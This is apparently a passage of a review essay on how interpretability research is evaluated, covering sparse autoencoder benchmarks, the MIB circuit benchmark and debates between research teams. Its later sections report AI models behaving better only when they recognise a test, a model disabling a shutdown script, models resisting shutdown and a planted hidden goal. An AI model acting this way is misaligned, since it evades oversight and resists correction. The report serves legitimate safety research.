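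Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on all six scores he tried, but it still reached 0.744 on probing with five features, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. It beat guessing because, among thousands of random features, a few will correlate with almost any concept. A researcher who saw only the 0.744 might think the random SAE had learned something.

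In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model instead of the SAE. According to Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs found features even in models that had learned nothing. This test is closer to the 2018 weight test for saliency maps. The result suggests that some features reflect the text rather than anything the model learned, as with the probes on random versions of BERT.

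Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the baselines. Training each SAE took them about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so three baselines would add about a day and a half.

### Testing SAEBench itself

Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its scores, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five.

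Chanin began the audit by measuring noise, running each test five times on the same SAE and changing only the random choices made during testing. If s is the standard deviation of the results, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is reliable at the usual 95 per cent level. The multiplier is this large partly because both scores are noisy and partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

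The version of TPP that switches off 50 features had an average score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.083. Suppose a researcher tests an established SAE once and gets 0.094, then tests a new design once and gets 0.150. The new score is 60 per cent higher, but the difference of 0.056 could easily be noise. The new design would have to score at least 0.177, nearly double the old score, for a single test of each to show a reliable improvement. With three tests of each SAE, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.05, so the averages would only just confirm a gain of 0.056.

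Karvonen and colleagues had mainly reported TPP with 20 features switched off. The average score there was 0.045 and the smallest reliable difference was about 0.063, so even doubling the average would not be a reliable improvement. Other scores were much more precise. For the new version of probing with five features, the average was 0.800 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008.

Chanin then tested whether the scores measured quality, using 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with 16,384 planted features. Probing scores generally rose with the share of planted features that an SAE had recovered. TPP scores with ten features switched off were unrelated to that share. SCR scores with ten features switched off tracked it reasonably well, but a perfect SAE built from the planted features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, better SAEs tended to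 get worse SCR scores.

Chanin also tracked the scores during training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP fell as training continued, although reconstruction and probing improved. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Dropping them would leave Matryoshka SAEs with three of the five scores on which they came first in 2025: absorption, RAVEL and the original probing score. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker but still stands.

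The last test was the closest to SAE researchers' everyday work. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, three times each, and calculated 34 scores for all of them, counting versions of the same score separately. The setting explained clearly more of the variation than chance would for only seven scores. For nine scores, a different SAE ranked first in each of the three rounds of training. The rankings from different scores were moderately correlated when the SAEs had very different designs, averaging 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for these four similar SAEs.

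Four of the seven successful scores were basic measures, mostly of reconstruction, which SAEBench was supposed to improve on. The other three were two versions of the new probing score and one part of RAVEL. The remaining 27 scores may not all be flawed, because nobody knows the true ranking of the four SAEs. The SAEs might be about equally good at everything except reconstruction, in which case a score showing no difference would be correct. Either way, a researcher could not have used most of these scores to choose the best setting.

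### The pace of SAE research

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, it wrote that its progress was "much slower than it could have been" because it had measured reconstruction at a given sparsity instead of performance on practical tasks. Reconstruction improved, but the team didn't know how to interpret the remaining error or how small it would have to be for an SAE to be useful. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make a model's internal activity interpretable in general. It learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful requests, and doubts that it could have confidently decided to cut back on SAE research without them.

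This is unusually direct evidence about the pace of research, because the researchers say that they changed course and why. But they made that judgement in hindsight, and the practical tests depended on some of the earlier work. Both Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs that Google DeepMind had released in 2024. If someone had run the same tests on the first SAEs of 2023, defenders could reasonably have blamed a failure on immature technology. The stronger criticism is that reconstruction remained the main measure through many new designs, when researchers could have used a set of probing tasks to find out much sooner that the gains were not carrying over to practical tasks.

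Chanin instead expects SAEs to improve through many small changes, which researchers can accumulate only if their scores are precise enough to detect each one. He therefore wants better benchmarks, with more datasets and less noise. The two views are partly compatible, since the most reliable of the newer scores in his audit came from Kantamneni and colleagues' practical test. In SAEBench, though, that score compares SAEs only with one another, so a design could improve steadily on it and still do worse than an ordinary probe.

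Work on SAEs has continued, including at Google DeepMind, which announced a new collection called Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as its retrospective. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million words and word fragments with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the 500 million result. For one design, however, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million closely matched those learned from 500 million, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would use much less computing but get a largely different set of features. The 29 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because SAEs trained twice on the same data may not match either. Chanin cites a study in which such runs shared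 only about 30 per cent of their features.

Five months after Chanin advised against SCR and TPP, Ghosh and colleagues described SAEBench as the standard benchmark and reported all eight of its scores, including those two. They found that TPP hardly changed with the amount of data, and inferred that SAEs need relatively little data to separate one class from another. The audit suggests that TPP may have hardly changed because it hardly responds to the quality of an SAE.

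## A shared benchmark for locating mechanisms in language models

Someone looking for the part of a model that does a particular job could use SAE features, circuits or raw neurons. SAEBench covers only SAEs, and for a long time no common test covered all three. Researchers who proposed a new method picked their own models, tasks and scores. In April 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to test whether new methods were real improvements.

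MIB has four tasks. The first is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are sums with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and school science questions. Four of the five models are ordinary language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The fifth is a small model with a planted circuit. MIB pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual, an altered version with a different correct answer. Some of the test inputs are private, so researchers have to upload their results to get a score on them.

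### Scoring a circuit

The first track, circuit localisation, treats a model as a network of components joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to another. A method gives every edge an importance score. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent of edges, then the top 0.2 per cent, and so on up to 50 per cent. Each time, it overwrites all the other edges with the values they have on the counterfactual input. It then calculates

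faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the counterfactual one, and m(none) is its value when every edge has counterfactual values. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3 units, and favours "John" by 3 units when every edge is overwritten. If a circuit with 10 per cent of the edges favours "Mary" by 1.5, its faithfulness is (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.75.

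MIB computes two scores from the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits with up to 20 per cent of the edges and 1.2 for all larger ones, the CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.06, and the CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

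Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push the model away from the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out does better than the whole model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had already warned that choosing only the most helpful edges discards components that matter because they hurt performance. A CPR of 2 therefore means that the circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the model does. The CMD is the relevant score for understanding how the model works.

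### Scoring the location of a concept

The second track, causal variable localisation, starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a task. One hypothesis about addition is that the model works out whether to carry a 1 and stores the result somewhere. To test a proposed location, researchers run the model on 12 + 13, which needs no carrying, and on 17 + 28, which does. They then copy the location's contents from the second run into the first. If the location holds the carried digit and nothing else, the model should answer 35 instead of 25. The score is the percentage of such pairs for which the output changes as predicted.

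The simplest location is a set of neurons, which here means single entries in the list of numbers that a layer computes. A concept may instead be spread across many entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this case. DAS rotates the list into new coordinates and copies some of them from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Training adjusts only the rotation, until the copying changes the model's answers as the hypothesis predicts. DAS is supervised because someone has to supply the hypothesis and the pairs of inputs.

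### The first results

Mueller and colleagues found that two kinds of method did best at locating circuits. One learns which edges to keep through training. The other, attribution, estimates the effect of overwriting each edge. Measuring this effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every edge, so edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates it from gradients. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the original input and its counterfactual, much as Integrated Gradients does for images.

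*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later gave scores for these two methods. The best version of the newer method, EAP-IG, had a higher CPR than EAP on all 11 combinations of model and task, so it was clearly better at finding circuits that perform well. On CMD it scored better on four, tied on four and scored worse on three, so it is doubtful whether it was better at finding circuits that behave like the model.

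DAS led on the second track. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over its layers.

| What the method copies | Country a city is in | Carried digit | Position of the correct option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole list | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Selected SAE features | 50 | 38 | 58 |
| Selected neurons | 53 | 47 | 66 |
| Coordinates found by DAS | 58 | 54 | 77 |

In Arad and colleagues' figures, neurons had a higher average than SAE features in all 12 comparisons. When each method used its best layer, SAE features scored one point higher in three of the 12. The same procedure selected the neurons and the features, so the difference comes from the features themselves.

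Mueller and colleagues concluded that the results made them more confident that the field had made real progress. The improvement from EAP to EAP-IG supports this conclusion, at least on CPR. The SAE results count against it, because SAEs did no better than neurons despite a great deal of work to find something better.

### An open competition

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a competition in 2025. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), appeared on 14 May with a deadline of 1 August. Anyone could submit up to twice a week to a public leaderboard, and the organisers scored entries on the private test inputs.

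Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the variable track, submitting ten methods in total. The turnout was small, and some of the entrants overlapped with each other or with the organisers. Most of the variable-track team also belonged to the Munich team in the circuit track. The team from the Technion in Israel included two of the competition's organisers and several people who had helped to build MIB. Only the teams from Munich and the Polytechnic University of Milan came from outside the group that ran the competition and built the benchmark.

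In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the Munich team of Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods. They used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep, then averaged the result with the scores from three versions of EAP.

The Technion team (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), in a paper also titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are chosen. On two combinations of model and task, 9.1 and 6.5 per cent of edges looked helpful in some samples of the data and harmful in others, so the team filtered out these inconsistent edges. They also required circuits to contain a minimum share of helpful edges, and replaced the usual edge-by-edge selection with an optimiser that searches for the best set as a whole.

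The newest idea came from Milan, where Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored complete paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges. The table compares each team's main entry with the baseline on the three combinations that every team attempted.

| Method | CPR, names, GPT-2 | CPR, names, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
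| EAP-IG (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| Munich | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| Technion | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Milan | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Munich raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 (15 per cent), with most of the gain on GPT-2, which means its circuits performed the task better. Its average CMD did not improve, so the circuits were no closer to matching what the model does.

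Arad and colleagues call the gains notable but say there was no clear winner. Their results table makes some of the gains look larger than they were, because it compares the entries' private-test scores with baseline figures that match those Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test. On GPT-2, for example, the Technion entry's 1.89 appears to beat a baseline of 1.85, but the baseline's private-test score was also 1.89. The Technion entry covered six other combinations as well, and beat the listed CPR baseline on five of them.

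The baseline was also hard to reproduce. Mondorf and colleagues could not match it exactly and advised readers to treat their public-test scores with caution. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for EAP-IG with the usual selection on GPT-2's public test, compared with the published 1.85. That gap is larger than any entry's improvement over the baseline.

On the variable track, the Munich team extended DAS with non-linear functions, which can bend the coordinates as well as rotate them. For questions about cities, one version raised the scores on Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country, and from 63 to 72 for language, but it did not change the score for the carried digit.

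These gains were the largest and most consistent in the competition, but also the hardest to trust. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compared linear and non-linear versions of this kind of search on a simple reasoning task. Success with linear maps depended on the layer, which seemed to show where the model kept each variable, but the differences between layers vanished with non-linear maps. A flexible enough map can itself compute the concept from whatever information the layer contains, as a probe can on a random network. Arad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more controls. The simpler and less flexible of Munich's two versions did about as well as the other, which is mildly reassuring.

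### Small steps and new ideas

The competition is the most direct evidence on how a shared benchmark affects the pace of this research, although three groups are very few to generalise from. Within 11 weeks, it produced several refinements and one new approach, all measured on the same inputs. The best overall entry combined existing methods.

The benchmark also produced a useful negative result. The Technion's optimiser was much better than the usual procedure at finding sets of edges with a high total score, yet the circuits it found were hardly more faithful. Without a fixed test of the final circuit, the higher totals would have looked like progress. Nikankin and colleagues inferred that the edge scores are inaccurate, so further work on selection will achieve little until someone improves the scores.

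The new approach did worse. The leaderboard accepts only scores for components or edges, so Brunello and colleagues had to add up the scores of all the paths through each edge, which discards the information that made their method different. They attribute the poor results on Qwen-2.5 to a search that covered too few paths, since the model has many more layers than GPT-2. A four-page report written to a deadline may not be the best test of the idea, and a low place on the leaderboard could discourage others from pursuing it.

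Researchers have continued to use MIB to test new methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique from image recognition, and needs one backward pass through the model, while their version of Integrated Gradients needed ten.

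Arora and colleagues' main finding came from a different test, of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons that favoured SAE features over neurons had taken the neurons from the output of each block. Arora and colleagues used the values inside the block instead, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, around 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. As with Anthropic's probes, a weak baseline had made SAEs look better than they were.

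### One model, many circuits

A leaderboard score describes one circuit found from one set of examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit changes when the examples change. They resampled each task's data 100 times, so that some examples appeared more than once and others dropped out, and ran EAP-IG on every version. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges with 14 in common score 14/26, or 0.54.

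Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was about 0.8 with newly generated examples or paraphrased prompts. Changing the method could reduce the overlap even more. On one task, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.09.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2, it typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This would multiply the computation for each result by 100, which is practical for EAP but not for slow methods.

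A model can use the same mechanism even when the circuits extracted from it have different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models as they copied a word from earlier in a sequence, using groups of words that ranged from rare to common. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the rare-word circuits were larger and had different edges. A researcher who compared only the size and edges might have concluded that the models handle rare words differently. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the word groups were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

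Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods pick one of many interchangeable circuits. This is the same problem as units A and B in the dead-salmon paper, but in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It makes low overlap less alarming, but a high MIB score therefore cannot show that a circuit is the model's only way of doing the task.

### How the score depends on the test

Faithfulness also depends on which edges researchers keep. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the method did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This problem affects MIB less, because MIB counts all those edges towards the circuit's size.

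The ranking of methods can change too. In models larger than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy on the copying task. ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time and checks the effect, recovered 79 to 99 per cent with circuits of the same size. Makou and colleagues explain that taking the highest-scoring edges can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. MIB's procedure builds connected circuits, which may be why EAP-IG does so well on MIB.

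Evaluators must also choose how to overwrite the edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to this choice, and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. MIB always uses counterfactual values, which makes entries comparable but favours methods that also use them. Milan submitted one version that replaced each path's effect with a counterfactual one and another that removed it. On GPT-2, the first had a CPR of 2.24 and the second 0.72. Brunello and colleagues had expected the first to score higher because the benchmark itself uses counterfactuals.

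The tasks are also very different from the behaviours people now want to understand in language models. Choosing between two names or adding two small numbers has one short correct answer and an obvious counterfactual. Arora and colleagues point out that real text is messier, and that for many interesting behaviours nobody has a hypothesis from which to construct paired inputs. It is hard to choose a counterfactual for a deceptive answer in a long conversation. A method could improve on MIB without becoming more useful for such cases.

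### Planted circuits

InterpBench is a set of small models trained to compute their answers in a prescribed way, so their correct circuits are known, unlike those of ordinary models. MIB includes one of these models, and methods rank differently on it than on the rest of the benchmark. The version of EAP-IG with the best overall record on ordinary models scored 0.71, the lowest of the five attribution methods that Arad and colleagues list. Another version of EAP-IG scored highest, at 0.81, and random selection scored 0.44. None of the competition's entries has a score for this model.

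Results from one small model are not enough to overturn a ranking, and a circuit that researchers forced into a model may be tidier than the circuits that ordinary training produces. Planted mechanisms are still valuable for testing whether an evaluation procedure works. Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules and confirmed, by disabling components directly, that six of the models used different components for each rule. Their procedure detected the difference in those six, so insensitivity is probably not the reason it found no difference between rare and common words.

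MIB scores where a mechanism is, so a circuit could top the leaderboard without anyone knowing what its components do. Planted circuits can also be used to test explanations of components, because each circuit comes with a known account of what its parts are for. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of this explaining by hand, and builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can take over the work.

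## Two research teams on when to start measuring

A leaderboard for circuits is useful only if researchers know what a good circuit should do. In March 2024, a year before MIB appeared, two researchers at Anthropic argued that interpretability researchers often don't know things like this yet, and that standard scores can mislead them until they do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar doubts about scores, but in December 2025 it concluded that researchers should test every project on an objective task and usually start looking for that task within weeks.

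### Looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, begin with the history of science. People saw cells under a microscope long before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. Chemists recorded the lines in the spectra of the elements long before Bohr used them to work out how electrons behave. Olah and Jermyn think research on model internals is at a similarly early stage, because researchers still dispute its basic ideas, including whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. Most researchers trained in mature fields and may have brought habits that don't suit a new one.

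A mature field usually has a short list of plausible hypotheses, and a single measurement can help decide between them. For example, physicists can design a measurement of gravitational waves that should give one result if general relativity is right and another if a particular rival is right. But in the 1800s nobody knew about nuclear reactions, so physicists testing explanations for why the Sun shines would have chosen a wrong one even if they had chosen the best available.

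Single numbers also leave out a lot. Olah and Jermyn give the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same average, spread and correlation but look obviously different on a graph. One is a loose straight line, one is a smooth curve, and each of the other two has a single stray point that distorts the correlation.

Olah and Jermyn most harshly criticize papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it very carefully. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that copies only the outward form of science. Error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, not whether it tracks the property. For example, one version of SAEBench's TPP score was unrelated to an SAE's quality, so measuring it more precisely would not have helped anyone choose an SAE.

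Olah and Jermyn suggest that such numbers are popular partly because they are easy to defend. Colleagues will at least accept that a researcher who presents data in a standard format is doing science. Line plots also need a single number for each point, whereas showing thousands of features in detail usually takes custom interactive software. Olah and Jermyn still want researchers to measure things, but they want qualitative findings to count as results in their own right. They also want researchers to develop new metrics from those findings and to treat the metrics sceptically at first.

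### A penalty with better scores and worse features

Their example of a misleading metric came from Anthropic's own work on SAEs. The usual sparsity penalty grows in proportion to a feature's strength, so it makes the SAE understate strong features. For example, if the correct strength is 10 and the loss is (10 − h)² + 2h, the loss is lowest at h = 9. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues described a penalty based on tanh, a function that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. This penalty still pushes weak features towards zero, but it barely grows once a feature is strong, so h can stay close to 10.

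The new SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance at the same sparsity, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced the problem to features that were active very often, some more than 10 per cent of the time. They couldn't fix it and put the idea aside. The standard scores alone would have favoured the new penalty, which supports Olah and Jermyn's argument.

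Later results support it less. In June 2024, Anthropic tested TopK and another new SAE design, both of which also had more of these very common features than standard SAEs. Two researchers, without knowing which SAE each feature came from, rated 100 features from 1 to 5 on how consistent the feature's pattern was and how complex an idea it represented. They found no discernible difference between the designs. The very common features also seemed acceptable when the SAE was sparse enough. The researchers concluded that the tanh result might not have been as bad as the team had thought. By January 2025, the SAE training method that Anthropic recommended to other groups included a tanh penalty, combined with JumpReLU.

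The SAEs had also changed in many other ways by then, so the original verdict may have been right about the earlier SAEs. Still, inspecting features had led the team to shelve an idea that it later used. The first doubts about that decision came from a more controlled inspection, which was partly a measurement because it used blinding and a fixed scale.

### Structure too complex to be an accident

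Researchers who rely on inspection need a way to tell a real pattern from an imaginary one. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise, a fault in the instrument or a copy of something else. When Robert Hooke published his drawings of cells in the 17th century, he didn't need statistics to show that the cells were real, because a flawed lens can distort an image but doesn't produce rows of tiny compartments.

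They argue that such a finding is still credible even if the researcher looked at hundreds of dull things first and reported only the striking one. Selective reporting is usually a problem because, as the dead salmon showed, a few tests out of many will give a positive result by chance. But if a pattern had a one in a billion chance of arising by accident, the chance of seeing one like it in 100 attempts would still be only about one in ten million. Nobody can calculate this probability for a picture, so the argument works only for patterns that are far beyond reasonable doubt.

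One of their examples from AI is DeepDream, a program that alters an image to exaggerate whatever a network detects in it. Another is a set of curve-detecting units in an image-recognition network. The weights connecting these units form an orderly pattern, and Olah and Jermyn say people could argue over what the pattern means but not over whether something is there.

Olah and Jermyn use saliency maps as their main warning. Some of these maps look highly structured, but most of the structure comes from the photograph, so it isn't evidence about the network. They conclude that researchers need some other argument or experiment to support the maps, not that the maps are worthless. Whenever several things interact, such as a network and its input, researchers who attribute structure to one of them have to rule out the others.

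This requirement is hard to meet because text is also highly structured, which may be why SAEs find features even in language models with random weights. To rule out the text as the source of these features, researchers can compare the trained model with random models, as the dead-salmon paper recommends. The signal of structure therefore often depends on the same null baselines as the stricter tests.

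It also can't show that researchers have described a pattern correctly. The SAE feature that missed "living room" in French was not noise, but its description was wrong. Olah and Jermyn admit it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and suspect this is one reason scientists distrust it.

### A task for every project

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind give the opposite advice for the same reason. They too had found it easy to fool themselves, most recently with SAE scores. They recommend choosing a meaningful goal, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Their goals concern the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

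Success at a good proxy task should convince researchers that they have made progress towards the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, because nobody knew what a smaller error would imply. A lie detector that scores perfectly on a benchmark fails too if it only recognises models that write "I should lie now".

In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before releasing it and found a rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern for being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy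 task is to stop a current model from doing so. The subtracted pattern might have contained something else that caused bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but say researchers have to check for it.

Projects can also start from curiosity, but the team sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks. Until then, researchers can follow whatever interests them, although they should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, they look for a task that would confirm what they found. If there isn't one, they should drop the project or extend the limit once. Slower work, such as designing new kinds of network, can have a longer limit.

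The task used for confirmation can be small. When researchers changed the SAE features that track whether a language model recognises a person or place, the model output "I don't know" in response to simple questions or gave made-up answers to questions it would normally decline. The team considers a confirmed prediction like this much better evidence than a plausible description of a feature.

### Simple methods first

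Nanda and colleagues also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with quick methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a simple probe, and developing new ones only when these fail. They say that interpretability researchers, themselves included, tend to prefer sophisticated techniques because they find them more satisfying.

The team applied this rule when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished. It did this even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they investigated no further.

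This quickly answered their question of whether the behaviour had an innocent explanation. But nobody learned how the model weighs conflicting instructions internally. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could only speculate about the reason, because it had no access to those models' internals.

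Simple methods may also work now for reasons that won't last. One such method, prefilling, forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. A commenter on the essay objected that this works because current models don't check for it, and that more capable ones probably will. A comparison on today's models could then favour prefilling over a method that would work better on more capable models. The commenter suggested training models to check for prefilling and repeating the comparison. Nanda's team is wary of such artificial models because researchers can end up studying quirks that real models don't have.

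### Can a task measure understanding?

A common objection to proxy tasks is that they are too narrow to measure what interpretability is for. Nanda and colleagues respond by citing the blind test by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which researchers looked for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. Success is clearly defined because the goal was planted, but the researchers have to find out something true about the model, not just improve a score.

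The exercise answers the objection in principle, but only partly in practice. The researchers also had some of the training documents, and Nanda and colleagues concede that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through them. A team could therefore succeed without understanding how the model works internally, and the same approach might not find a goal that nobody had planted. Withholding the documents would make the exercise a better proxy.

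Other tasks of this kind don't need a planted goal. Researchers who think they understand why a model deceives someone could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Nanda's team had also proposed that a single pattern of internal activity controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing the pattern should make the model comply. Other researchers can test this without agreeing on a definition of understanding.

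*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the proposal but identifies a different gap in it. Nanda and colleagues don't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. They recommend looking for flaws in the task and testing on different kinds of data, but researchers would first have to think of the right flaw to look for. Olah and Jermyn could object to a proxy task as they do to any other metric, because its value depends on an unproven link to something else.

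Yogesh's objection, in the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is about incentives. Yogesh argues that research can aim either to understand a model or to improve a result, and that the second aim tends to crowd out the first. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it have to compete with people who don't. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat simple methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

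Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It uses a language model to translate another model's internal activity into text. Anthropic says that the translation can describe things that aren't in the activity, and that nobody can tell which part of the activity produced which part of the text. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't good evidence for Yogesh's argument, because nothing shows that pressure to beat simple methods caused it. The shutdown experiment is a better example, because the researchers stopped looking for an explanation once they had solved the task.

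### The defence of ambitious reverse engineering

Days after the Google DeepMind essay appeared, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of completely understanding neural networks, which Nanda's team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which reveals only a little with each attempt and can easily mislead the programmer. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step and exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show warning signs before it fails.

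Gao still wants researchers to measure how good their explanations are. They can test a description of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, replacing the real values with the predictions, and checking whether the model still performs well. For a circuit, they can disturb everything outside it and make the same check. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind. A test that every method fails can't show which one is closest to passing, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually tighten them. This creates an incentive problem, because a new circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an old one. Gao proposes that the field give researchers much more credit for rigour.

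Gao cites two explanations of fairly simple behaviours as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and used a slightly stricter test. But they had trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 researchers had studied an ordinary model. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models, and says the comparison is harder to make until it does.

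One commenter doubted the goal was possible, because nobody could keep track of all the detail in a large model. Even partial explanations are hard to trust, because when researchers disable one component of a model, others can compensate. The commenter also couldn't see why explanations should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would accept ones that were merely more reliable than the alternatives. Another commenter thought the difference would matter when developers use an interpretability method to correct a model. This rewards the model for hiding whatever the method detects, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

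Nanda's team wants to judge reverse engineering by what it achieves on practical tasks, but doesn't say it should stop. The team holds studies of very small models to a higher standard because their results may not carry over to larger ones. Gao's simple circuits would be hard to justify under that standard. Gao accepts that the technique can't be applied directly to the largest models, but expects a fully understood small model to teach researchers how to understand a bigger one. If Gao is right, the work might not help with any practical task for years.

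### How long curiosity should last

The two teams agree about metrics more than their advice suggests. In the same 2024 update that reported the blind ratings, Anthropic wrote that SAEs should ultimately be judged by whether they help people understand a model, for example by debugging it, steering it or finding circuits. It also said that existing evaluations didn't measure what the team cared about. Both statements fit the views of Nanda's team. The teams disagree mainly about whether researchers should spend years on discovery without using a task to test whether they are making progress.

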